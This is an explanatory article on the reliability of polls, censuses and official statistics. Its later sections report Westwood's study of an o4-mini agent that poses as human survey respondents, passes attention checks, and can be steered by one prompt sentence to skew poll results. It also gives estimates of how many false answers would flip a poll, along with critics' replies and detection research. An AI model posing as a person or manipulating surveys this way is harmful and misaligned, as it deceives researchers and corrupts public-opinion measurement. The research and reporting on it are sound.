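# AI and the reliability of polls, censuses and official statistics

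## How a society measures itself, and how AI bears on it

Official statistics are figures that government statistical offices produce under professional rules, such as the unemployment rate, the inflation rate or the census count. Opinion polls, mostly run by private firms, news organisations and research institutes, cover much of what official statistics leave out, such as how people intend to vote or what they think of a new law. Central banks use these numbers to help set interest rates, governments to share out money, and businesses to plan. Nearly all of the figures depend at some point on people answering questions truthfully. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, put that in doubt because they can now fill in a questionnaire about as fluently as a person can. But people had been refusing to answer for decades before that, and much of the trouble with today's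 numbers has nothing to do with AI.

### The instruments

A census is meant to count everyone, usually once every ten years. Because it is slow and expensive, statistical offices survey a sample of households in the years between. The US unemployment rate comes from one such survey, the monthly Current Population Survey, which also covers income, poverty and health insurance. A narrower survey collects the rents paid by 50,000 households, according to the blog Conversable Economist's summary of an April 2026 Brookings Institution paper by David Johnson, Maggie Meinhardt and John Sabelhaus; the cost of shelter makes up about 30% of the US consumer price index.

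Business surveys question employers and shops. One US survey collects headcounts, hours and earnings from about 700,000 workplaces. It counts jobs rather than people, so someone with two jobs appears twice, but only once in the household survey.

Administrative data are records that an agency keeps for another purpose, such as tax or benefit files, and that statisticians reuse. For earnings, they are often much more accurate than people's own reports. But agencies design these files for their own work, so coverage can be incomplete. US unemployment-insurance wage records, for example, cover more than 90% of the workforce but leave out federal employers. Some facts are not in any file. A person counts as unemployed only if they are out of work and looking for a job, and it is hard to find out whether someone is looking without asking them.

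An opinion poll is a survey too, commonly of a thousand to a few thousand people. Pollsters rarely have an outside record to check their results against, except on election day.

### Random samples and volunteers

A thousand people can stand for a country if they are chosen at random. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred well. Drawing names at random does the job of stirring. Researchers draw a probability sample at random from a list covering the population, so people cannot volunteer themselves. In the United States the list is often the Postal Service's file of home addresses. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, usually online and for small rewards. Pollsters like these panels because they are cheap and quick.

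Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three randomly recruited panels with three opt-in samples, each of about 5,000 adults. In the summer of 2021 Pew, a US research institute, put the same questions to all six groups and checked the results on 28 items against benchmarks such as large federal surveys and the official vote count. The random panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, the average errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points. The random panels did worse on turnout in the 2020 election, which all three overstated by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the correct figure.

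Pew runs one of those random panels, so it has a stake in the result. Enns and Marshall, who work for Verasight, a firm that sells both random and opt-in surveys, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (2026) that random recruitment no longer guarantees an accurate survey. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, its head of methods, accepts that opt-in polls may give similar results when the question is what all adults think about a topic such as the president, and that some random polls have been far off because pollsters corrected them badly. The opt-in samples do worst on young adults and on rare behaviour.

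### What a low response rate does

The response rate is the share of the people or households sampled who complete the survey. A low one looks like an error, and it isn't one in itself. What matters is whether the people who answer differ from those who don't on the thing being measured; the error that results if they do is called nonresponse bias. It is roughly the covariance between people's willingness to answer and the thing measured, divided by the average response rate. (Covariance is a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and it is zero when they are unrelated.)

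A hypothetical town has 100,000 people in its workforce, half of them under 40. Among the younger half 8,000 are unemployed, and among the older half 2,000, so the true unemployment rate is 10%. The town sends them all a questionnaire, and 30% of the younger people and 60% of the older people reply. Of the 45,000 replies, 3,600 come from unemployed people, so the survey puts unemployment at 8%. The formula gives the same shortfall. Willingness times unemployment averages 0.036, while the product of the two averages is 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045. The difference, −0.009, divided by the average willingness of 0.45, is −0.02, or two percentage points too low.

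If response rates fall to a tenth of what they were, to 3% and 6%, the town gets 4,500 replies, 360 of them from unemployed people, and the result is still 8%. If 3% of each age group replied, the result would be 10%, give or take chance. But a low response rate raises the maximum possible error. When 90% of people reply, the missing tenth can move the result by at most 10 percentage points, but when 3% reply, the replies alone cannot rule out an error of almost any size.

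The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva, who compiled 59 studies and found very little correlation between nonresponse and bias. In one experiment, Pew ran its usual five-day survey, which had a 25% response rate, alongside a longer and more rigorous one that reached 50%, and 77 of 84 results were statistically indistinguishable. But the Belgian health survey, with a 61% response rate, gave an estimate of poor health 19% lower than that of the Belgian census, which had a 96.5% response rate.

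Statisticians correct what they can by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population totals. If the town's census shows that half the workforce is under 40, the statisticians count each younger reply twice, and the estimate returns to exactly 10%. This works because age explains all of the difference in willingness to reply in this example. Suppose instead that unemployed people in both age groups are also half as likely to reply as their employed neighbours. The same weighting gives about 5.4%, and the statisticians could not detect the error from the data.

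People who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys, which biases estimates of volunteering. Because this is true within every age group and education level, the National Research Council concludes that the usual adjustments cannot correct the bias. Imputation, which fills in a missing answer with an estimate from similar cases, can also produce bias if the people who skipped the question differ from those who answered it.

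### Large and precisely wrong

Meng rewrote the covariance formula so that the size of the sample shows up in it. Instead of willingness, take what actually happened: each person in the population either answered (1) or did not (0). If f is the share of the population in the sample, the standard deviation of that record is √(f(1−f)). A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, so dividing by f leaves

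error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between answering and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answer across the population, in other words how much people differ. This is algebra and needs no assumption about how the sample came about, provided that the recorded answers are true. In the town, ρ is −0.06 when 45% reply and only about −0.014 when 4.5% do, and the error is two points both times. The smaller the share of the population in the sample, the less correlation it takes to do the damage.

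Random sampling works because it keeps ρ to roughly one over the square root of the population, which is 0.00006 for the about 255 million adults in the United States. When people choose for themselves whether to respond, nothing keeps ρ that small. Meng estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for whether people said they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. With that correlation, 2.3 million responses give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

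Statisticians had a rare chance to see this happen during the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had administrative counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with those counts.

| Survey | Answers | How people came into it | Error by mid-May 2021 |
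|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | invitation in the Facebook news feed | 17 points |
| Census Bureau's Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | text or email to households whose contact details the bureau had | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | panel recruited by post from random addresses | 4.2 points |

By the end of May, the Delphi–Facebook survey estimated that 70% of adults had received a first dose, against 53% in the CDC's data, according to Harvard Gazette's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to ‘big data paradox’* (2021). A true random sample of 250,000 would typically miss by a tenth of a point. Meng's identity gives a correlation, ρ, of about 0.01. Although this is close to zero, it left the survey no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

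Both large surveys drew people at random, one from active Facebook users and the other from about 81% of the Census Bureau's address list. Random selection doesn't prevent bias if the list is incomplete and the people who reply differ from those who don't. The Delphi–Facebook team did not weight by education, and people without a college degree were under-represented by nearly 20 points. The Census Bureau weighted by education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high.

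The same pattern appeared in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys there. The one with about 25,000 respondents a week missed the official vaccination figure by 37 points on average, while the one with about 2,700 missed it by 14.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that the correlation does not separate sampling bias from other kinds of survey error, and that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. A survey that gets the level wrong might still get the trend or the ranking of places right. The Delphi–Facebook ranking of the states agreed poorly with the CDC's in March 2021 (rank correlation 0.31) and fairly well by May (0.78). The survey's trend was wrong throughout, because its error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May.

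The identity also lets statisticians compare a large administrative file with a small survey. Officials once asked Meng and other statisticians whether they would rather have a representative 5% sample or tax data of unknown quality covering 80% of the population. The statisticians chose the 5% sample, and chose it again when the tax data's coverage was raised to 90%. For a yes-or-no question on which the country splits evenly, a file covering 80% with a ρ of 0.05 gives an error of 1.25 points, about what a random sample of 1,600 would typically give. With a ρ of 0.005, the file would be about as accurate as a random sample of 160,000. So the choice depends on who is missing from the file and why, and an agency that doesn't know this can't tell how accurate the file is.

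### Two response rates for one panel

A good modern poll has a very high response rate among the panel members it invites, but a very low one once recruitment and dropout are counted. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* reports that 5,166 of the 5,602 panel members invited to a wave in late August 2026 completed the survey, or 92%. But Pew builds the panel by writing to random addresses, and only 12% respond to the recruitment survey. Of those Pew then invites to join, 74% agree, and 40% of those who agreed were still active when the August wave began. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

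The 92% shows that members are committed and that Pew knows a lot about the few who miss a wave. The 3% is the relevant number for judging whether the panel resembles the country, and the stated margin of error of 1.6 points covers only random sampling error. The best evidence that the absence of the other 97% does not distort the results is the 2021 benchmark comparison, in which the random panels did well on most items but badly on turnout. People who join panels are more civically engaged than other people. Pew now weights its panel by volunteering and by validated turnout and vote in 2024, along with age, education, race and many other characteristics.

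Most of the targets for that weighting come from government surveys, such as the American Community Survey for age and education and a supplement to the Current Population Survey for volunteering. Private polls therefore inherit any errors in those surveys.

### Where AI comes in

AI bears on measurement by three routes: false answers, simulated answers, and a subject that changes quickly while statisticians are trying to measure it.

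Long before AI, opt-in panels had bogus respondents, people who answer without regard to truth in order to collect the reward. Surveys now also face AI respondents, software agents that run on language models and pose as people. The political scientist Sean Westwood has built one that passes the usual checks. Another new problem is the AI-assisted answer, which a real person submits but a language model wrote in whole or in part. Meng's identity does not account for either problem, since it assumes that the recorded answers are true.

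Random recruitment helps, mostly by making cheating less profitable. Kennedy imagines a fraudster with five AI-run accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at a dollar apiece, who would make $30,000 a month. Pew's panel members have one account each, take fewer than two surveys a month and receive $11 per survey on average, so the same fraudster would make $22. This argument applies to people who cheat for the money, but not to a genuine panel member who pastes in a chatbot's reply. Kennedy accepts that this could happen, though not on a scale that would matter.

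In silicon sampling, a polling firm knowingly replaces interviews with a language model's predictions of how people would respond. Running the model a million times reduces the random variation in its output but not the gap between its answers and the public's, which is the same problem as in the vaccination case. According to Kennedy, studies so far have found that the models tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate how much people disagree.

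Surveys can go wrong even when nobody misuses AI, because the subject they measure is changing fast. As AI spreads through workplaces, governments want to know how many firms use it and which jobs it affects, but they have to find out with surveys designed for slower change. The vaccine surveys were off by only a few percentage points in January 2021, when few people had had a dose, but by May they were far off. If people who use AI are also more willing to answer online questionnaires, surveys of AI use could go wrong in the same way, with the error growing as use spreads.

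These problems add to older pressures. The National Academies' *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) found that response rates were falling in every wealthy country years before chatbots were in use, and that paying people or calling them repeatedly raised costs and often failed. The share of households answering the Current Population Survey has fallen from almost 90% ten years ago to nearer 60% now. Johnson, Meinhardt and Sabelhaus point to the number of surveys and worries about privacy as causes. Britain's statistics office suspended its usual unemployment estimates in 2023 because too few households were answering its Labour Force Survey. Politics is another pressure, since elected governments set the budgets of statistical offices and in many countries appoint their heads.

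Cost links the old pressures to the new ones from AI. As interviews become more expensive, pollsters move to cheaper methods. The cheapest are opt-in panels, which AI respondents can join, and simulated answers, which need no respondents.

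## An AI agent that passed the checks of online surveys

Firms that sell opt-in samples screen out bogus respondents partly with test questions. The most common is the attention check, which has a known right answer. For example, one line in a list of statements may tell the reader to tick "strongly disagree". People who click through without reading usually get it wrong. Westwood (2025) found in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that a language model posing as a person almost always answered such questions correctly. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025 and won one of the journal's annual prizes (Dartmouth, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, 2026).

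The agent is a program built around o4-mini, a language model that OpenAI released in April 2025. For each run, the program randomly drew a persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, party and home state, using probabilities based on census figures. The program gave the model the persona, the answers it had already given in that survey, and about 500 words of written instructions (a prompt) telling it to answer as that person plausibly would. The prompt gave no guidance on particular questions. Westwood developed it by trial and error on two groups of questions, then left it unchanged for everything else.

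A separate part of the program could enter the answers on a live survey page. To save time, he left it out of most of the tests and had the model answer the questions directly. He ran each main experiment 300 times, with a new persona each time, and the study covers 43,800 evaluations across 139 questions.

### What the 99.8% measures

The agent took each of 20 attention checks, drawn from four published papers, 300 times. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and got 18 of the 20 questions right every time. It also never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president, as some respondents do when they tick boxes at random.

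Other traps ask for something that is easy for a language model and nearly impossible for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly or translating a passage into Mandarin, so a respondent who manages it is probably a machine. The agent declined such tasks in 97.7% of cases. Most of the exceptions were attempts at a calculus problem, mainly by personas with postgraduate degrees.

The answers also fitted the personas. Average monthly rent rose from $591 in the lowest income bracket to $2,154 in the highest. Personas under 25 had 0.19 children on average and those aged 35 to 44 had 2.05. An 88-year-old persona with three children reported spending no time at children's sports events, with the explanation that the children had grown up. Personas with postgraduate degrees named the correct state capital 95.5% of the time, compared with 30.0% for those who had not finished high school.

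Each questionnaire is believable by itself, but a few hundred of them together look odd. No persona under 30 owned a home, although some Americans of that age do. The agent got 74.8% of state capitals right overall, which Westwood calls unrealistically high. On a psychological scale of how much people want to see the existing order torn down, it averaged 1.14 out of 7 and never agreed with two of the statements. A researcher who looks at respondents one at a time is unlikely to notice any of this, but a firm that compares thousands might. Westwood did not compare the agent's answers with those of a human sample, and he doesn't claim that they match the public's.

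The model answered 99.8% of the attention-check questions correctly, but press accounts presented the result more broadly. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the agent "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time", and Campaigns & Elections' *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows* gave the same figure as its rate of getting past standard quality checks. Dartmouth's own announcement went further and said that every detection method now in use had failed. The figure doesn't cover the checks that firms run on accounts, devices or behaviour on the page, because in most of the runs the agent never touched a survey page. Westwood did demonstrate the full process on a live page, which shows that it can work but not how often it succeeds.

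### One added sentence

Westwood next tested whether someone could steer the agent's answers. With the ordinary prompt, the agent named China as America's main military rival in 86.3% of runs and Russia in the rest. When he added one sentence forbidding any answer that was negative towards China, China's share fell to 11.7% and Russia's rose to 88.0%. With the equivalent sentence about Russia, the agent named China in 100% of runs. When he translated the whole prompt into Russian, Mandarin or Korean, the agent still answered in English.

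Telling the agent to favour one party but to keep reporting its own party truthfully also worked. Without the instruction, the agent approved of President Trump in 34% of runs. The pro-Republican version raised that to 98.3% and the pro-Democratic version cut it to zero. On a question about the 2028 presidential election, the Republican share rose from 38.3% to 97.3% with the pro-Republican version and fell to 1% with the pro-Democratic one.

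The mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents among the personas hardly changed. Pollsters often weight by party, but that would not correct this kind of false answer, because a Democratic persona that backs the Republican candidate still counts as a Democrat.

Agents can also bias a survey without being told to. On the 2028 question, the uninstructed agent's answers favoured the Democrat by 56.3% to 38.3%, so a fraudster who ran copies of it purely for the money would unintentionally push a close poll towards the Democrats.

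The agent was also tested on a survey experiment, in which researchers show different versions of a question to randomly chosen parts of the sample. The experiment asks about a US military strike on another country, which some respondents read is a democracy and others read is not. Among human respondents, 50% supported striking the non-democracy and 41% the democracy. The agent's figures were 57% and 23%. It had guessed the purpose of the study in more than 84% of runs, and its answers exaggerated the effect that the researchers were looking for. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the exaggeration was only about three points. Careless respondents mostly obscure an effect, but an agent like this one would enlarge it, and researchers are less likely to look for errors that support their hypothesis.

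### How many false answers reverse a poll

Suppose candidate A leads candidate B in a poll of n people, and call the lead L, as a share of the sample. A then has L × n more supporters in the sample than B. Each false answer for B closes the gap by one, so B moves ahead as soon as the number of false answers, m, satisfies

m > L × n

In a poll of 1,500 people, a two-point lead is a lead of 30 people, so 31 false answers that all favor the trailing side would reverse it. Slightly fewer are enough if the pollster stops at a fixed number of completed surveys, because the false answers then replace real ones. Weighting also affects the number needed, because an answer that the pollster counts twice has the same effect as two answers.

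Westwood collected seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging 1,599 people each, and calculated that adding 10 to 52 answers would have changed which candidate led. In a poll of average size, those numbers correspond to leads of 0.6 and 3.2 points, which are plausible for that race.

He also calculated how many it would take to put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error, and got 55 to 97. After m false answers, B leads by m − L × n people in a sample that has grown to n + m. For that lead to exceed a margin E,

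m > n × (L + E) / (1 − E)

With E at 2.7 points, the formula gives 55 for the smallest lead and 97 for the largest, which matches his range exactly. A pollster would publish a margin of about 2.7 points for one candidate's share in a sample of this size. But the margin for the gap between two candidates is nearly double that, because in a two-way race a sample with too few of one candidate's voters usually has too many of the other's. By that stricter standard, creating a clear false lead would take 102 to 146 answers.

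| A's lead (poll of 1,599) | False answers to put B ahead | To put B ahead by more than 2.7 points | By more than 5.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 10 | 55 | 102 |
| 1 point | 16 | 61 | 109 |
| 2 points | 32 | 78 | 126 |
| 3.2 points | 52 | 97 | 146 |

These numbers are alarmingly low, but the leads they overturn were already within sampling error. If A is truly ahead by 0.6 points, B will lead by chance in about four out of ten random samples of 1,599. If A is ahead by 3.2 points, B will still lead in about one in ten. A careful pollster would have called all seven polls too close to call even without false answers.

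The more serious danger is to polling averages. Random errors largely cancel when a poll aggregator, an organisation that publishes an average of many polls, combines them, but false answers that all favour the same candidate do not. Westwood simulated an attacker who adds fewer than 30 answers to each of five polls out of ten, with 1,500 people in each poll. That was enough to make a narrow lead in the average look like a tie. Thirty answers shift the lead in one poll by about two points, so thirty in each of five polls shift the average of all ten by about one. None of the five would look like an outlier.

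He puts the computing cost at about five cents a survey, so 52 completed surveys would cost $2.60. He acknowledges that this leaves out the much harder task of getting the answers into the poll, since the attacker must create accounts and the panel must then select those accounts for the survey. He thinks that polls which recruit at random from home addresses or telephone numbers are probably immune, and that polls open to anyone who arrives through a link or an advertisement are the most exposed.

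In a hypothetical panel with 100,000 real members, agents would have to make up about 3% of respondents to add 52 false answers to 1,599 real ones. If the panel invites members at random, and agents and people accept equally often, the attacker needs around 3,250 accounts. If agents accept every invitation and people accept one in five, the number falls to 650. Either way, the attacker has to get hundreds of invented people past the panel's sign-up procedure, although the same accounts could then answer every later poll that uses the panel.

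### Answering a survey and living in a panel

Critics have concentrated on this gap between completing a survey and getting into one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that his paper and others like it run together three different risks:

- AI-assisted answers come from real people, usually on questions that ask for a written reply.
- An agent handed a survey link completes the whole survey alone, but a person has found the survey and passed on the link.
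- An agent living inside a panel has its own account, receives invitations and completes one survey after another, with no person involved and without arousing the firm's suspicion.

AI-assisted answers and autonomous agents require different evidence and different defences. Westwood's tests concern an agent given a survey link, though in most of them the model received the questions directly. Yet to support the suspicion that AI fraud is already happening, his introduction cites a study in which 34.3% of respondents recruited through one platform admitted using AI on open-ended questions. The critics are right that this figure measures AI-assisted answers and is little evidence about autonomous agents.

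They declare an interest in the dispute. Andrew Gordon, one of the five, works for Prolific, a firm that recruits people for online studies, and David Rothschild used to advise it. In the letter, they cite Prolific as an example of a platform with strong defences. PNAS received the letter in February 2026 and rejected it in May, and the five then posted it as submitted.

Westwood published the code that generates the answers and the code for the analysis, but kept back the scripts that submit answers to a survey site. The letter's complaint that he withheld his code, so nobody can independently validate his central claims, is therefore only partly fair. Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026), in *Just Be Human*, rebuilt the answering part from his published prompt and personas, and found that a standard classifier was highly accurate at telling its answers to a set of psychological puzzles from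 those of real people. So outsiders can test what the agent answers, but they can't run the complete system against a firm's technical defences without writing the missing scripts themselves.

The letter's main objection is that he never tested whether the agent could open an account with a managed panel and keep it undetected over many surveys. Firms such as Prolific track each member's history and devices and look for unusual patterns across the whole membership. In a separate article, *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon makes much the same point about money as Kennedy does about Pew's panel, and adds that a cheat who is caught loses the earnings and the account.

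The argument about money is weaker against someone willing to pay to move a poll. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran agents on an expanded version of Westwood's prompt, and their tests caught every one that worked without human help. The only purpose-built agent that escaped had a designer who knew the tests in advance. It cost $6.23 per survey, far more than the $1 that participants earned. Fifty-two surveys at that price would cost $324, a small sum for a political campaign or a foreign government.

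The real barrier is therefore getting accounts, and the evidence on this favours the critics. Zhang and colleagues, who have no declared tie to Prolific, examined how the platforms with the fewest suspicious answers enrol people, and concluded that these procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. They did not find the same on every platform, and a pollster who buys respondents through a marketplace may not know which panels they come from.

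### Westwood's answer

Westwood had already given part of his answer to the critics in the paper. He does not claim that AI respondents dominate panels, and he expects that nobody will be able to measure exactly how many there are. But he doubts that firms that already let in much cruder bots will keep out better ones.

He has also replied to a study that Prolific funded and Gordon led, which found few signs of AI agents on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that he declined an invitation to work on it. He pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result, and that outsiders could not verify the study because the firm had not given them access to its detection tool. Gordon has publicly invited him to run his agent against Prolific's checks. Each side is withholding something the other would need, and neither has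 published the test that would settle the dispute. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, concedes in an open letter that the capability is real and will improve, but describes the present threat as more hypothetical than empirical.

In July 2026 he gave the keynote at a survey conference in Taiwan, where he stood by his findings, according to the Taiwan Empirical Survey Data Platform's *Conference Recap* (2026). He called detection an arms race that today's methods will eventually lose. He also named polls that he still trusts, including those by YouGov, the *New York Times* and *The Economist*. YouGov runs an opt-in panel, so he evidently doesn't reject all opt-in polling. He objects to firms that will not disclose how they vet people. In the paper, he says researchers should ask every panel provider how often it re-verifies its members, how many surveys each member takes and whether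 members log in from where they claim to live.

The best models are now much stronger than o4-mini, and agents that operate a web browser are ordinary consumer products, so people can have a survey filled in without building a special program. They don't need a large company's model either. In an experiment reported in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), models small enough to run on a single machine passed the attention checks in every run.

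A stronger model still needs a panel account, and a panel's identity checks stop an attacker who has to invent hundreds of people. Those checks do much less about a genuine member who has passed them all and then gives the survey link to an agent. Such a member isn't trying to swing an election, but the agent's answers may still favor one side. Westwood's uninstructed agent favored the Democratic side by 18 points, so 100 such answers would add a net 18 to that side. If the members' own votes would have split evenly, that would be enough to reverse a one-point Republican lead in a poll of 1,599.

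## How many survey answers AI now writes, and how they are detected

Published estimates of how many online survey answers come from AI range from under 1% to over 80%, mostly because researchers counted different things. Some looked for AI respondents, while others looked for AI-assisted answers. Estimates of AI assistance differ greatly depending on whether researchers counted people who had ever used a chatbot in a survey or answers that a chatbot had helped to write. Estimates also vary with the website the respondents came from.

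### Counting agents

The broadest count of agents comes from Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms and checked them with a detection tool that Prolific developed. Retraction Watch reports that the tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the samples as probably not human, but about 16% of the 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace where people do small online jobs for pay.

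Even the 16% probably includes few responses written by language models. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed little comprehension of the questions, whereas three AI chatbots given the same survey did better than the human respondents on nearly every measure. MTurk's problem therefore seems to be an older kind of bot, a script that fills in forms without understanding them.

All of this depends on the tool, which looks for signs that software is operating the browser. In its validation test it flagged all 125 surveys that agents completed and none of the 124 that people completed. The test was small, though. With no errors in n trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), which is 2.4% for each group here. The 125 agent runs also came from only five programs, with 25 runs each: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and an agent that Prolific's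 own engineers had built to avoid detection. Runs of one program tend to look alike, so the test is better evidence about those five than about other agents. Any agent that the tool fails to detect would be missing from the count.

Prolific paid for the study, and Westwood rightly objects that outsiders cannot test its tool. This means nobody else can check the assumption behind the count, though it doesn't show that the count is wrong. The study also used people with high approval ratings, whose earlier answers the company had judged reliable, whereas most agents would probably be in newer accounts.

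In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026) ran their own tests for AI agents on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people whom the team had verified in person. Even the lowest platform rate is several times the share of AI respondents that Gordon and colleagues found anywhere but MTurk, but a failed test doesn't prove that an agent was at work. People who answer carelessly at home could fail, as could those who paste the question into a chatbot, and people tested in person are likely to pay more attention. Chen and colleagues conclude that some platforms currently seem to have few agents.

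### Counting people who use a chatbot

The 34% figure that Westwood cited comes from *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), for which Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked about 800 Prolific members whether they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Zulkey (2024), writing for Stanford's business school, describes the figure as the share who had ever used such tools, so someone who did so in one survey counts the same as someone who does it every time.

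Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched by time the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 Prolific members who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Members had sent ChatGPT a message during 12,564 of their 712,930 submissions. A language model classified ChatGPT's reply as supplying some part of what the study asked for in 7,100 of these, or 1% of all submissions. Yet 68% of the members had made at least one such submission.

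The two figures are consistent because these members had made about 1,750 submissions each. Just 21 of the 408 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The rate did not detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026, which is surprising given how much chatbots improved in that time.

The 1% estimate may be too low or too high. Three quarters of the members also used another AI service, whose records the team did not have, so the estimate misses some assistance. People who cheat a lot may also be reluctant to hand over their records, although those who declined the second request used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. In the other direction, people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average member does, which would make the estimate too high for members as a whole.

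The 1% is also an average over all kinds of task, many of which give people little reason to consult a chatbot. Rates are higher on tasks that require more writing. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) recorded keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants and looked for answers that were too long for the keys pressed. About 9% had submitted such an answer, despite measures to deter them. In the experiment behind *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, up to 24% of people summarising a scientific abstract used a language model even after the researchers asked them not to.

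The 45% figure comes from Anne-Marie Nussberger's team at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports AI-shaped answers in up to 45% of submissions, some of them unmistakable, such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". However, according to the team's account of the pilot study, 45% is the share of participants who copied or pasted anything on a page with an open question. Some had certainly pasted from a chatbot, but others may have copied a phrase to look it up or pasted in a draft of their own. For the main study, the team blocked copying and pasting and added traps for bots. This time 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% included a word that appeared only in text invisible to people. By June 2026, Nature's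 *Will AI ruin the social sciences — or revolutionize them?* (2026) had presented the 45% as the team's estimate of how many responses people copy and paste from language models.

The highest estimate is for MTurk. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) gave the same five-minute survey to about 50 people on each of two platforms in the summer of 2025. Xu and Malkin suspected AI help if a participant both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. Xu and Malkin found no sign of browser agents, which were not yet widely available. Prolific's tool flagged only 16% on MTurk, which suggests that most of the AI text there comes from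 people with a chatbot open in another window. The tool looks for automated browsers and is not designed to flag this.

Asking people whether they used AI to answer a survey is a poor way to find out how many did. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted using it, although the researchers suspected five of them. On MTurk, 39% admitted it, about half the share the researchers suspected. To spare people the embarrassment of admitting it, Sehgal and colleagues used a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true of them, so nobody can tell which ones. By comparing lists with and without the statement about AI, they estimated that 14% of Prolific members had ever used it in a study, compared with the 11% who said so when asked directly. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of 1,201 Prolific participants reported that AI had written or chosen answers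 for them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed people who study and use crowdsourcing platforms, and 9 of the 155 respondents admitted filling in part of the survey with AI.

Even small amounts of AI assistance can distort results, by shrinking some estimates and inflating others. Asher and colleagues calculated that undetected cheating at the level they found would shrink measured effects by 10%, and that a study might need up to 30% more participants to compensate. Westwood and Samuel Frederick projected that AI help in 4.4% of answers would inflate another estimate by 2.3 percentage points. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood and Frederick did not first apply the usual methods for discouraging and filtering out such answers, so their rate is probably higher than a careful researcher would see.

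### What detectors catch

Software for spotting AI text works best on long passages, and survey answers are short. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested how much this matters with a benchmark called ASURRE. They took three surveys from before 2020, so people wrote all the original answers, and had language models imitate those answers in three ways. The model polished a person's own answer, wrote an answer from the question alone, or, in the hardest case, acted as an agent imitating one particular respondent through the whole questionnaire.

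They scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen AI response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best existing detector for each survey scored between 0.81 and 0.93 on answers written from the question alone, and between 0.64 and 0.74 on polished ones. The best scores against the imitators averaged 0.61. Wang and colleagues did better, at 0.75, by looking at all of a respondent's answers together, for example at how much they varied in length.

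A detector with a score of 0.75 still misses most imitators when it is allowed few false alarms. If one person in a hundred may be wrongly flagged, the new method catches 15.5% of imitators and existing detectors catch 4.5%. If five in a hundred may be, the new method catches 28% and existing detectors catch 12%.

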